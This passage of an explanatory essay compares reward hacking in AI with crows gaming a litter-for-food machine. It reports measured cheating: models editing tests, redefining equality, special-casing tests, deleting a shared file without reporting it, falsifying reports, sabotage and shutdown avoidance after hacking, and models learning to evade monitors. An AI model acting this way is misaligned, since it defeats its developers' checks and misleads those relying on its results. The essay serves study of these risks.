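METR also varied the instructions on one task and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results as percentages, which work out to o3 cheating in 16 runs under the original wording and 16 when the prompt asked it not to cheat. It cheated in 14 runs when asked not to "reward hack", and in 14 when told that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. When METR asked for only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended, o3 cheated in 19 runs. With 20 runs per wording, chance could account for these differences, but none of the instructions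 came close to stopping the cheating.

METR paid people for good scores on its tasks, so they had a reason to cheat too. METR knows of only one person who used an exploit like the models'. People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did that.

### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

It can be hard to tell whether a high score came from a clever solution or an exploit. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by making tasks that no honest solution can pass. They took programming tasks from two established benchmarks and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the task descriptions. In one task, a function has to count certain whole numbers between 10 and 20. The right answer is 2, but the altered test accepts only 3. The researchers told models to follow the description over the tests, so any model that passed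 had cheated.

Some alterations were of this "one-off" kind. Others added a second test that contradicted an existing one, so no ordinary function could satisfy both. The harder tasks came from SWE-bench, a benchmark that uses real software projects. To check these tasks, the researchers ran the known correct solution and an empty one against the altered tests. They discarded any task that either solution passed, which removed 8.8 percent of the one-off versions and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones.

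GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. It cheated on only 2.9 percent of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, which are short, self-contained puzzles. Models could make up to ten submissions and were shown which tests had failed after each one. Averaged over all the models, allowing repeated attempts raised cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33 to 38 percent.

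The models cheated in four ways. They edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. They wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it. They redefined equality, as o3 had done. They also counted how often a test had called the function and changed the answer on the second call, so that two contradictory tests could both pass. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods fairly often.

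These percentages measure how often a model cheats when an honest attempt is certain to fail, not how often it cheats in ordinary work. The researchers did the equivalent of setting the litter dispenser's sensor to reject all genuine litter, so any substitute the sensor might accept is more likely to earn food.

Cheating rates also depend on a few words in the prompt. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent when the loosest prompt asked models to follow the specification and pass all the tests without modifying them. Its rate fell to 1 percent when the strictest prompt told models to stop and explain if a test was flawed. For o3, the strict prompt lowered the rate from above 85 percent to 33 percent. Some of the cheating under the loose prompt is arguably an attempt to follow an impossible instruction, since the prompt asked models to pass every test. That explanation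 is weaker for SWE-bench, where GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of the conflicting tasks even with a strict prompt.

Because every pass is a known cheat, the tasks can also test the monitors used to detect cheating elsewhere. Language models that read the transcripts caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on the short puzzles, but only 42 to 65 percent on the SWE-bench tasks. If a monitor catches half of all cheating, a true rate of 20 percent will be measured as 10 percent. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, therefore treats the rates from its own monitor as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards institute, had people confirm each successful cheat it reported, but warns that its transcript tool may have missed others.

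Each task in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) can be done honestly, but also contains a planted shortcut that sets off an automatic detector when a model uses it. The method is much like leaving marked pebbles beside a litter dispenser and counting how many turn up inside.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched publicly in December 2026. It measures how often agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools) cheat "to complete ordinary tasks", as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

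| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's broad definition of cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Because this did free up space, a sensor that measured only free space would have triggered the reward.

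An average over 25 scenarios can hide how a model's cheating is distributed. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4 percent, and so does a model that cheats in 4 percent of runs in every scenario. A company whose work resembles the one bad scenario would see much more cheating from the first model. The scores are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the tracker can't reliably rank models with similar scores, though it can separate the top of the table from the bottom.

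GPT-5's 76 percent in 2025 can't be compared directly with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent, because GPT-5 faced tasks with no honest way to pass. The difference therefore doesn't show that OpenAI has nearly solved the problem. Better evidence of progress comes from within Gray Swan's table, where Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5.

Other results from 2026 were much worse. Rogero, who surveyed them for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a METR report in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. The software company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at programming tasks. The reviewing model classified 63 percent of the successful attempts as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out. Agents also cheat outside tests. In real coding sessions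 examined by the research organisation Transluce, they often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and nearly 2 percent of the sessions contained a severe case.

Rogero found mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more. They did in Cursor's tests, except for OpenAI's models, and in ImpossibleBench, except for Anthropic's. In SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. A more capable model can find more exploits, but it can also solve more tasks honestly, so the two effects may partly cancel out.

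Agents have also worked together to find out how a scorer works. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents' main motive seems to have been to understand how the scorer worked. Crows, by contrast, have shown no interest in the sensor except as a way to get food.

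### Whether a trained model aims at reward

A crow wants peanuts before it encounters the machine, but a language model doesn't start out wanting reward. The training program computes the reward after the model has finished its answer and uses it to change the model's weights. The model usually never sees the reward, and in ordinary use none is computed. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tasks. Its cheating there is evidence of what it had learned in training, much as a crow that drops caps into a disconnected machine shows what it learned when the machine worked.

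Some alignment researchers argue that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and that this computation need not refer to reward. They conclude that a trained model does not aim at reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip". The model may do this wherever it sees a difficult test, without any idea that it is being scored.

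Some reinforcement learning methods provably arrive at the behaviour with the highest reward, but the proofs hold only for agents that keep trying every option. A person who knows that a drug would be intensely pleasurable can refuse to try it because of what they already care about, so the drug never reinforces any behaviour. A learning agent's existing aims can likewise affect which actions it tries, and therefore which ones training can strengthen.

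This argument shows that a model need not learn to aim for reward, but it doesn't rule out that some will. Language models are trained on text about graders, benchmarks and reinforcement learning, and a model that works out what the grader rewards may well score higher. Training would then strengthen that reasoning along with the answers it leads to.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn reward and acts on it. Either can occur alone. The circling boat in CoastRunners hacked its reward without any concept of reward. A model that could rig its tests, but leaves them alone because a grader might notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. Such a model would do well on every test in the last few pages, but without a grader it would no longer have that reason to leave the tests alone.

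### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

Measuring reward-seeking requires changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour follows. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this by training models on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers that described the grader's preferences as established fact.

One set of documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second set reversed the two preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If G is the grader, D the opposing party and f the feature, the measure is

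grader gap = rate of f when G prefers f and D opposes it − rate of f when D prefers f and G opposes it

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, a gap of 50 points in the grader's favour. The gap would be zero for a model that simply likes comprehensions, because it would use them equally in both copies, and negative for a model that followed its users. The conflict between the grader and the user also rules out the innocent explanation that the model treats the grader's taste as a clue to the user's.

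The researchers applied this to versions of o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones, whether the opposing party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation. When the documents set two of those parties against each other without the grader, the gap stayed small. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to authority in general.

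Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the test with honesty. In one evaluation, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then can't finish the task without it. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and other copies had learned the reverse. The early version behaved much the same under both beliefs, but the late version's honesty depended strongly on which belief it held. A second evaluation, in which a model faces penalties unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

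Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose leanings they knew. They trained three models, one each to flatter the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each showed the largest gap in favour of the party it was trained to flatter. A model that Redwood Research had separately trained to hack rewards showed a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 before that training. The gap changed much less for a second hacking model, but Redwood had judged that this model had absorbed hacking less deeply.

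The 33 points are a reason for caution, because they show that a model can have a sizeable gap without any special training in hacking. The measure also doesn't distinguish between valuing the grader's approval for its own sake and valuing it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights, and it covers only one training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. That is one attempt by a course participant on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it does suggest that reinforcement learning alone isn't enough to produce a reward-seeker.

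### Why varied training might matter

The difference may come from how varied the training is. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, gives a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Seeking reward is one of them, since every training environment has a reward.

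A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model can succeed in an environment either through a trick that works only there or by working out what the grader rewards, which works everywhere. The odds that the model uses the trick start at 1 to 100, and the odds that it reasons about the grader start at 1 to 100,000. Suppose also that training lasts 20 rounds, and that each round doubles the odds of any strategy that works in that round's environment.

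If all 20 rounds take place in one environment, the odds of both strategies double 20 times, and the trick remains 1,000 times as common. If the rounds are spread over ten environments, the odds of each local trick double only twice and reach 1 to 25. Every round strengthens reasoning about the grader, so its odds still double 20 times and reach about 10 to 1 in favour. The real process would slow down as a strategy approached certainty, but the general strategy would keep its advantage.

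*Physics of RL* describes a toy model with the same logic. Enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end, however rare it was at the start. That this happens in real models is still a hypothesis. Variety also discourages narrow tricks, because one that works in a single environment is of little use across a thousand. A developer who adds environments to eliminate such tricks may therefore be selecting for a model that reasons about how it is graded.

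However, honest problem-solving also works in many environments, and models start out doing it far more often than they reason about the grader. Training favors reasoning about the grader only where the two approaches earn different scores, which happens when the tests have flaws or the instructions omit something the grader rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a trained model could also come to seek general targets other than reward but closely related to it, and that these would carry different risks.

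### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Several experiments suggest that learning to cheat on a task can change how a language model behaves in situations that have little to do with that task. The crow comparison stops here, because nobody would expect a crow that learns to deposit pebbles in a vending machine to start attacking other crows as a result.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained models to imitate more than a thousand examples of cheating on small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The models then exploited rewards in new settings and preferred graders who knew less. GPT-4.1 also behaved in ways that appeared in none of the examples, such as fantasising about setting up a dictatorship and trying to avoid being shut down. Because the models learned by copying examples, the experiment doesn't show whether a model that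 discovers its own exploits in reinforcement learning would change in the same way.

Anthropic addressed that question in November 2025. According to Rogero's summary of the study, a model that learned to hack its rewards during reinforcement learning became far more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Anthropic then trained the model on human feedback, a standard way to make a model behave well. The bad behaviour disappeared from casual conversations but persisted in more complex tasks, so a developer who checked only the conversations would have missed it.

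A plausible explanation for why cheating on a programming test leads to sabotage is that the model has learned from human writing what cheating means and what sort of character cheats, so training it to cheat also makes it more like that character. One result that supports this is that the spread from cheating to sabotage was weaker when Anthropic told the model during training that the cheating was allowed, even though its actions and rewards were of the same kind. If this explanation is right, the comparison with the crow fails here, because a pebble doesn't mean cheating to a crow.

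*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* adds evidence from four controlled environments, where models learned shortcuts such as overstating their confidence or altering a score they could access. Some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove. The models' normal performance scores sometimes stayed the same or improved as the shortcuts became more common, so a developer watching only those scores would have missed the problem.

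Cheating can also spread between models without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated.

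Having an AI reviewer reject the cheat gave limited protection, as 34 percent of the agents that saw the rejected cheat still cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70 percent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

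This part of the comparison with crows is fairly accurate. Klein expected crows to learn by watching one another, and Chasey's new jackdaw had watched the others before it made its first deposit. But a bird has to work out how to repeat a trick it has seen, while an agent can just copy the code.

### What else the crow leaves out

A crow can look for food elsewhere if a dispenser gives too little, and the wild crows in Vienna mostly ignored the machine. A model in training can't leave, and an agent usually has to keep working until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of letting models stop. They told models to submit a set phrase, which ended the run at once, if they found an error in the task. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but it reduced Claude Opus 4.1's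 much less. At least for OpenAI's models, much of the cheating came from having no acceptable way to give up.

A crow also can't read the designer's intentions. McDonald said the rooks used wood because they had no clear idea of what rubbish is, and METR gives a similar explanation for the boat in CoastRunners, which had no general knowledge of what a race is for. That explanation doesn't fit o3, which said ten times out of ten that its plan went against the user's wishes. A clearer explanation of the task might help a confused agent, but o3 mostly understood what the user wanted.

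AI training also involves far more attempts than the birds made. The record on Chasey's balcony was 14 deposits in a day. Zhong's toy experiment generated 38,400 answers per run, from 600 training steps with four groups of 16 answers each. At their record pace, the jackdaws would need about seven and a half years to make that many deposits. If one attempt in 10,000 hits on an exploit by chance, the jackdaws would have about a 4 percent chance of finding it in a month at that pace, compared with 98 percent for one toy run. Commercial training runs are far larger. A crow also stops when it is full, whereas a training program keeps pushing the model toward higher scores, and any exploit it finds ends up in every copy of the model.

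These differences make the crow a poor guide to how much cheating to expect, but it is more useful for predicting where cheating will occur. Whether a substitute brings more reward for the effort than litter depends only on how often the sensor accepts each and how much effort each takes, not on what the agent wants or understands. This condition fits the measurements on AI models fairly well. Cheating was far more common where o3 could read the scoring program, which made an exploit easier to find, and where ImpossibleBench tasks were impossible to pass honestly.

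The crow comparison can't explain the effect of the prompts. When Zhong and colleagues told GPT-5 to stop and report a flawed test, the cheating almost disappeared, even though the test still accepted the same cheats and rejected honest work. A notice on a dispenser wouldn't change a crow's behavior in this way. But similar requests barely changed what o3 did on METR's task, so designers still have to check whether a model that understands an instruction also follows it.

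## Ways to repair a reward and what each costs

Most repairs to a flawed reward reduce what an agent gains by cheating. Many also reduce what it gains from honest work, or take more of the designer's time and money.

### A second sensor

In the earlier litter example, a dispenser accepted 95 percent of litter and 10 percent of pebbles, so a bird earned 57 peanuts an hour from litter and 72 from pebbles. Suppose the owner adds a second, equally accurate sensor, and the machine releases a peanut only when both sensors accept the object. If the sensors err independently, a pebble passes both 1 percent of the time (10 percent of 10 percent), and a piece of litter does so about 90 percent of the time.

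| When the machine pays | Litter accepted | Pebbles accepted | Peanuts per hour from litter | Peanuts per hour from pebbles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only sensor accepts | 95% | 10% | 57 | 72 |
| Both sensors accept | 90% | 1% | 54 | 7 |
| Either sensor accepts | 99.8% | 19% | 60 | 137 |

The break-even rate for pebbles is now 7.5 percent (0.90 × 5/60), and the machine accepts a far smaller share of them. But it also rejects twice as much real litter as before, which matters most for a bird that is still learning, since it may give up after a few unrewarded deposits. To reject less litter, an owner could reward a deposit whenever either sensor accepts it, but pebbles would then earn more than twice as much as litter.

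The benefit of a second sensor depends on its errors being independent of the first's. Suppose that one pebble in ten is pale and light enough to fool both sensors every time, and that both reject all the others. Each sensor accepts 10 percent of pebbles when the owner tests it alone, but the pair also accepts 10 percent, so the second sensor adds nothing. A bird could learn which pebbles work and bring only those. If it took 20 seconds to find each one instead of 5, it would still earn 180 peanuts an hour. For a camera like the one on the Vienna machine, a scale would therefore be a better addition than another camera, because a pebble that looks like litter may still weigh too much.

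Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested how much the pattern of a sensor's mistakes matters in AI training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems that it could pass by replacing the test function. The model received a penalty whenever a monitor flagged it for doing this. One monitor was a larger language model that read the answers, and another was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They compared these with artificial monitors that started with the correct verdict and reversed it at random in 10, 30 or 50 percent of cases.

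With either realistic monitor, most of the ten training runs still ended in cheating. The artificial monitors that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time did as well or better, even compared with realistic monitors that were at least as accurate before training. Random mistakes have no pattern for a model to learn, but the realistic monitors missed particular kinds of cheating, and training made those more common.

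Nobody can use the artificial monitors in practice, because they require already knowing the right verdict. But the result is a reason not to choose a second sensor by its accuracy alone, since a less accurate one may protect the reward better if its mistakes are harder to predict.

### Random audits

A designer who can't check every deposit carefully can check a few of them. Suppose an agent earns H in an hour of honest work and C in an hour of cheating, where C is larger. The designer audits a randomly chosen share q of the hours. An agent caught cheating forfeits the hour's earnings and pays a further penalty F. On average, an hour of cheating is then worth (1 − q)C − qF, and it pays less than honest work when

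q > (C − H)/(C + F)

With one sensor, cheating earns 72 peanuts an hour (C) and honest work earns 57 (H). If an agent caught cheating loses only that hour's peanuts, the designer has to audit more than 21 percent of the hours to make cheating earn less than honest work. If the agent also loses another 300 peanuts, auditing about 4 percent is enough.

Audits can't easily fix the dispenser that pays by weight. A crow earns 720 peanuts an hour from pebbles and 2.4 from cigarette butts, so the designer would have to audit 99.7 percent of the hours. To audit only 5 percent, the designer would need a penalty of more than 13,600 peanuts, which a crow would need over 5,600 hours to earn from butts.

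Such a penalty would also ruin honest agents. If the auditor wrongly finds cheating in 5 percent of the honest hours it checks, an honest crow loses about 34 peanuts an hour on average, 14 times what it earns.

For an audit to deter an agent, the designer has to know which agent cheated, and the agent has to learn that cheating caused the loss. Audits therefore work poorly on crows. A dispenser can withhold food but can't take back what a crow has eaten, and most machines can't tell one crow from another. An owner who finds pebbles in the box at night could leave the feeder empty the next day, but that would hurt the birds that didn't cheat as much as the one that did, and the loss would come much too late for any bird to connect it with a pebble.

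People can learn this from a written rule. An AI model in training doesn't need to understand the rule, because the training program links each reward to the response that earned it. The comparison of C and H fits Wong and colleagues' results fairly well. With the artificial monitor that was 90 percent accurate, they estimated an expected reward of 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. They also found that adding easier problems to the training could reduce cheating. Easier problems raise H, so honest attempts need less protection.

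An auditor may also recognise only a share d of the cheating it checks, in which case qd replaces q in the formula. Auditing 25 percent of the hours with d at 90 percent gives a qd of 22.5 percent, which is just enough to protect the one-sensor machine. If d drops to 80 percent, qd falls to 20 percent and cheating becomes worthwhile again.

In AI training, d is likely to drop. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns rewards for completing a mission and penalties when an imperfect monitor detects that it broke a safety rule. If breaking the rule still increases its total reward after penalties, training favours an agent that treats the rule as an obstacle instead of as evidence of what its developers want. More training can also make the agent better at avoiding the monitor, and so less safe. Baum argues from incentives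 and doesn't estimate how often this happens. The analysis suggests that a designer should keep measuring d during training, using examples of cheating confirmed by other means.

Wong and colleagues found that monitors that intervened often or with large penalties suppressed cheating better, but models more often learned to evade them. When the monitor accounts for most of the differences in reward, the model mostly learns to satisfy the monitor.

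### Paying for a clean square

The owner could inspect the square every evening and put out more food the cleaner it is, instead of counting deliveries. The crows would then earn nothing by delivering pebbles, tearing up paper or taking wrappers from a bin. Russell and Norvig propose the same solution for the robot vacuum cleaner.

Birds could still take shortcuts, such as moving litter into the bushes or the next street. A reward for a clean training platform would have encouraged Chasey's jackdaws to keep leaving caps in the balcony planters.

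The larger drawback is that the reward comes late and goes to every crow. Suppose 20 crows use the square, and the owner puts out one extra peanut in the evening for each piece of litter removed. A crow that removes a piece can expect a twentieth of a peanut hours later, and a crow that does nothing gets the same share. For a crow to expect a whole peanut for removing a piece, the owner would have to put out 20 for each piece.

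The evening's food also depends on luck. On a rainy day with few visitors, the square stays clean without any help from the birds, so the owner still has the baseline problem.

These drawbacks are smaller when one agent controls most of the outcome and can wait for the reward. A city could reasonably pay a cleaning company based on the state of a square at the end of each month. For wild crows, a prompt reward for each delivery is probably the only kind they could learn from. In AI training, a single reward at the end of a long task leaves less room for padding than a reward for every step, but it provides little information about which steps helped.

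### Paying less for what the sensor measures

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom made the classic case for weaker incentives in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. The worker earns a salary plus a bonus for measured output.

Suppose that a city employs a cleaner who spends x hours a day picking up litter, which the city can measure, and y hours looking after the bins, which it can't. The cleaner receives a salary s and a bonus b for each hour's worth of litter, and chooses x and y to make

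s + bx − C(x, y)

as large as possible. C is what the effort costs the cleaner, and for this example let

C(x, y) = x²/2 + y²/2 + xy/2 − 6x − 6y

The last two terms mean that the cleaner would rather do a reasonable amount of work than none, even without a bonus. The term xy/2 means that more time on one task makes an extra hour on the other more tiring.

The cleaner keeps adding time on the bins until a little more would be unpleasant, which happens at y = 6 − x/2. Every two extra hours of picking up litter take an hour away from the bins. The cleaner keeps picking up litter until the unpleasantness of doing a little more equals the bonus for it, which gives x = 4 + 4b/3. Suppose also that the work is worth xy to the city, because neither task is much use without the other.

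| Bonus | Hours on litter | Hours on bins | Value to the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps because it gets more work out of the cleaner. At a bonus of 3 the benefit is gone, and at 6 the cleaner ignores the bins completely. The measured output triples from the top of the table to the bottom, so a city that watched only the litter figures would think every increase had worked. Because the city also has to compensate the cleaner for the extra effort, the best bonus is only about 0.9.

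In the extreme case, the cleaner cares only about total hours and finds both tasks equally tiring. Any bonus for litter then leads the cleaner to neglect the bins entirely, and a plain salary may be best. Holmström and Milgrom used this result to help explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure some of the work. They also suggested splitting jobs, so that one worker does the easily measured tasks for a bonus and another does the rest for a salary.

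This repair works only if the agent does something useful without a bonus. A crow doesn't care whether the square is clean. Giving it half a peanut per deposit instead of a whole one would halve its earnings from both litter and pebbles, so whichever earned it more before would still earn it more. In an AI system, the nearest equivalent to the cleaner's goodwill is the model's behavior before reinforcement learning, which several methods try to preserve.

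### Limiting how far training goes

A developer can stop training before the proxy does harm. Karwowski and colleagues, who represent rewards as directions, give a rule for when to stop. The developer estimates θ, the largest angle by which the true reward might differ from the proxy. A training step at an angle φ to the proxy can't lower the true reward as long as φ + θ is no more than 90 degrees. At the start the agent moves straight along the proxy, so φ is zero. φ grows each time the agent reaches a limit and has to change direction, and training stops when φ + θ passes 90 degrees.

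In the earlier example, a crow earned one peanut for a minute spent on litter and two for a minute spent on twigs. The angle θ between that reward and the true one is about 63 degrees. While the crow has spare time, φ is zero, so the crow can safely continue. Once its hour is full, it can earn more only by swapping litter for twigs, and φ jumps to about 72 degrees. The two angles now add up to 135 degrees, so the rule stops the crow after it has removed 20 pieces of litter, just before the harm begins. If the owner had wrongly assumed that θ was at most 10 degrees, the sum would have been 82 degrees, and the crow would have ended up spending its whole hour on twigs.

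In Karwowski and colleagues' simulated worlds, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it also gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of world. This is because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ might fall, even though the actual one might have kept rising. The method therefore suits tasks where a bad outcome matters much more than a missed gain, and where someone can estimate θ, for instance by having experts judge some of the agent's behaviour.

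Developers of language models more often rely on the KL penalty described earlier, which keeps a model close to the one they started with. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose the original model produces an exploit once in 10,000 responses, and the exploit earns a reward 1 point higher than any other response. At a β of 0.2, the exploit's odds rise by a factor of about 148, so it makes up 1.5 percent of responses. At a β of 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, so it makes up 69 percent. A fairly small change in the penalty can therefore determine whether an exploit stays rare or makes up most responses.

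The penalty depends only on how unusual a response is for the original model, so it holds back a brilliant honest solution as much as an equally rare exploit. Developers use reinforcement learning largely to get more of these solutions. Kwa and colleagues' result about heavy-tailed errors also still applies, so staying close to the original model doesn't guarantee that a higher reward reflects real improvement.

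### Rewards that stop growing

A designer can also let the reward level off, or saturate, so that an agent gains little by pushing the measure further. A daily limit of 20 peanuts per bird would cap the owner's losses, if the machine could recognise each bird. But it wouldn't make litter the better choice, because a crow could earn its 20 peanuts in under two minutes with pebbles, compared with 20 minutes with litter.

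The effect is different when cheating puts the reward at risk. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests giving an AI system a guaranteed reward for each task unless developers catch it undermining their control, plus a small bonus for doing the task well. Suppose the guaranteed reward is 1 and the bonus is 0.05. An AI that would otherwise miss the bonus can gain only 0.05 by cheating but could lose everything. By the formula for audits, a 5 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter it. If the AI instead earned 1 for success and nothing for failure, and could succeed honestly 35 percent of the time, the chance of being caught would have to be above 65 percent.

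Redwood Research compares an AI that wants reward to a hungry dog. The dog works hard for a trainer who can see it and controls the food, but has little reason to help when the trainer can't see it or a bag of food has spilled nearby. Satisfying the AI's desire for reward might free it to help with work that nobody can check well, such as safety research, if it also wants to help.

An AI whose wants are already satisfied may not try very hard, so the proposal keeps a small bonus. A worse possibility is that the AI also has more ambitious aims, which would still drive its behavior after the easily satisfied one is met. Developers also have to find out what the AI wants, which the post calls probably the biggest sticking point. The post describes two informal trials with Claude 4.6 Opus, which mostly denied having preferences of this kind, though in one trial it reluctantly chose a donation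 to charity. The proposal as a whole has not yet been tested in a serious experiment.

### Keeping the agent

Every repair that makes rewards harder to earn gives the agent a reason to leave. An agent stays only if honest work brings at least as much as it could get elsewhere, a condition economists call the participation constraint.

Suppose a crow can find food worth 30 peanuts an hour elsewhere in the park. With two sensors, it earns 54 peanuts an hour from litter when each piece takes a minute. As the ground gets cleaner, each piece takes longer to find. Once a piece takes more than 108 seconds, the crow does better elsewhere and stops using the machine, even though the park still has litter.

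An idle machine is better than one full of pebbles, though. Ideally, crows would earn more from litter than from foraging elsewhere, and more from foraging elsewhere than from cheating. The machine with two sensors meets both conditions at first, with 54 peanuts from litter, 30 from the park and 7 from pebbles. The machine with one sensor doesn't, because pebbles yield the most.

The owner can keep the birds longer by giving more peanuts per deposit, but only up to a point. At two peanuts per deposit, the birds stay until a piece of litter takes 216 seconds, and pebbles bring only 14 peanuts an hour. At five per deposit, pebbles bring 36 an hour, so birds that ran out of litter would turn to pebbles instead of leaving.

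For a model in training, the nearest equivalent to leaving is a stop option like the one Zhong and colleagues tested. A developer can reward an honest "I couldn't do this", but if the reward is too low, cheating still earns more, and if it is too high, the model will give up on problems it could have solved.

### Fixing the tasks a model trains on

The most direct repair in AI training is to remove the loophole. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, compared this with other methods. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model, on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by ending the program early or copying in the expected outputs. They then measured misalignment with several evaluations, including whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system. Models that learned to cheat became clearly more misaligned, but models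 trained with the loopholes patched did not.

Patching loopholes fixes both the cheating and its side effects without penalizing honest work. But a developer can patch only the loopholes someone has found, and a commercial training run may use many different tasks.

Loopholes can also do harm before reinforcement learning starts. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic game of combining given numbers to reach a target. A model could also pass by editing the numbers file or the test file. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat.

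The researchers then trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. Only 1.2 percent of these were cheats, which o4-mini had produced when it couldn't find an answer. After this training, several previously honest models learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one ended up cheating in more than 96 percent of its answers.

The cheats were in the data because the researchers, following common practice, had kept every solution that passed the tests. Filtering with a flawed test keeps the solutions that exploit its flaws. Khalifa and colleagues also found that penalties, warnings in the prompt, inoculation prompting and clean data each brought cheating below 20 percent, but only penalties and clean data preserved performance on the actual task. The researchers could check every answer exactly in this game, which makes cleaning the data and penalising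 cheats far easier than in most real work.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is cheating. Developers might want to penalise any reasoning that mentions a shortcut. In October 2026, Google described what happened when a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning.

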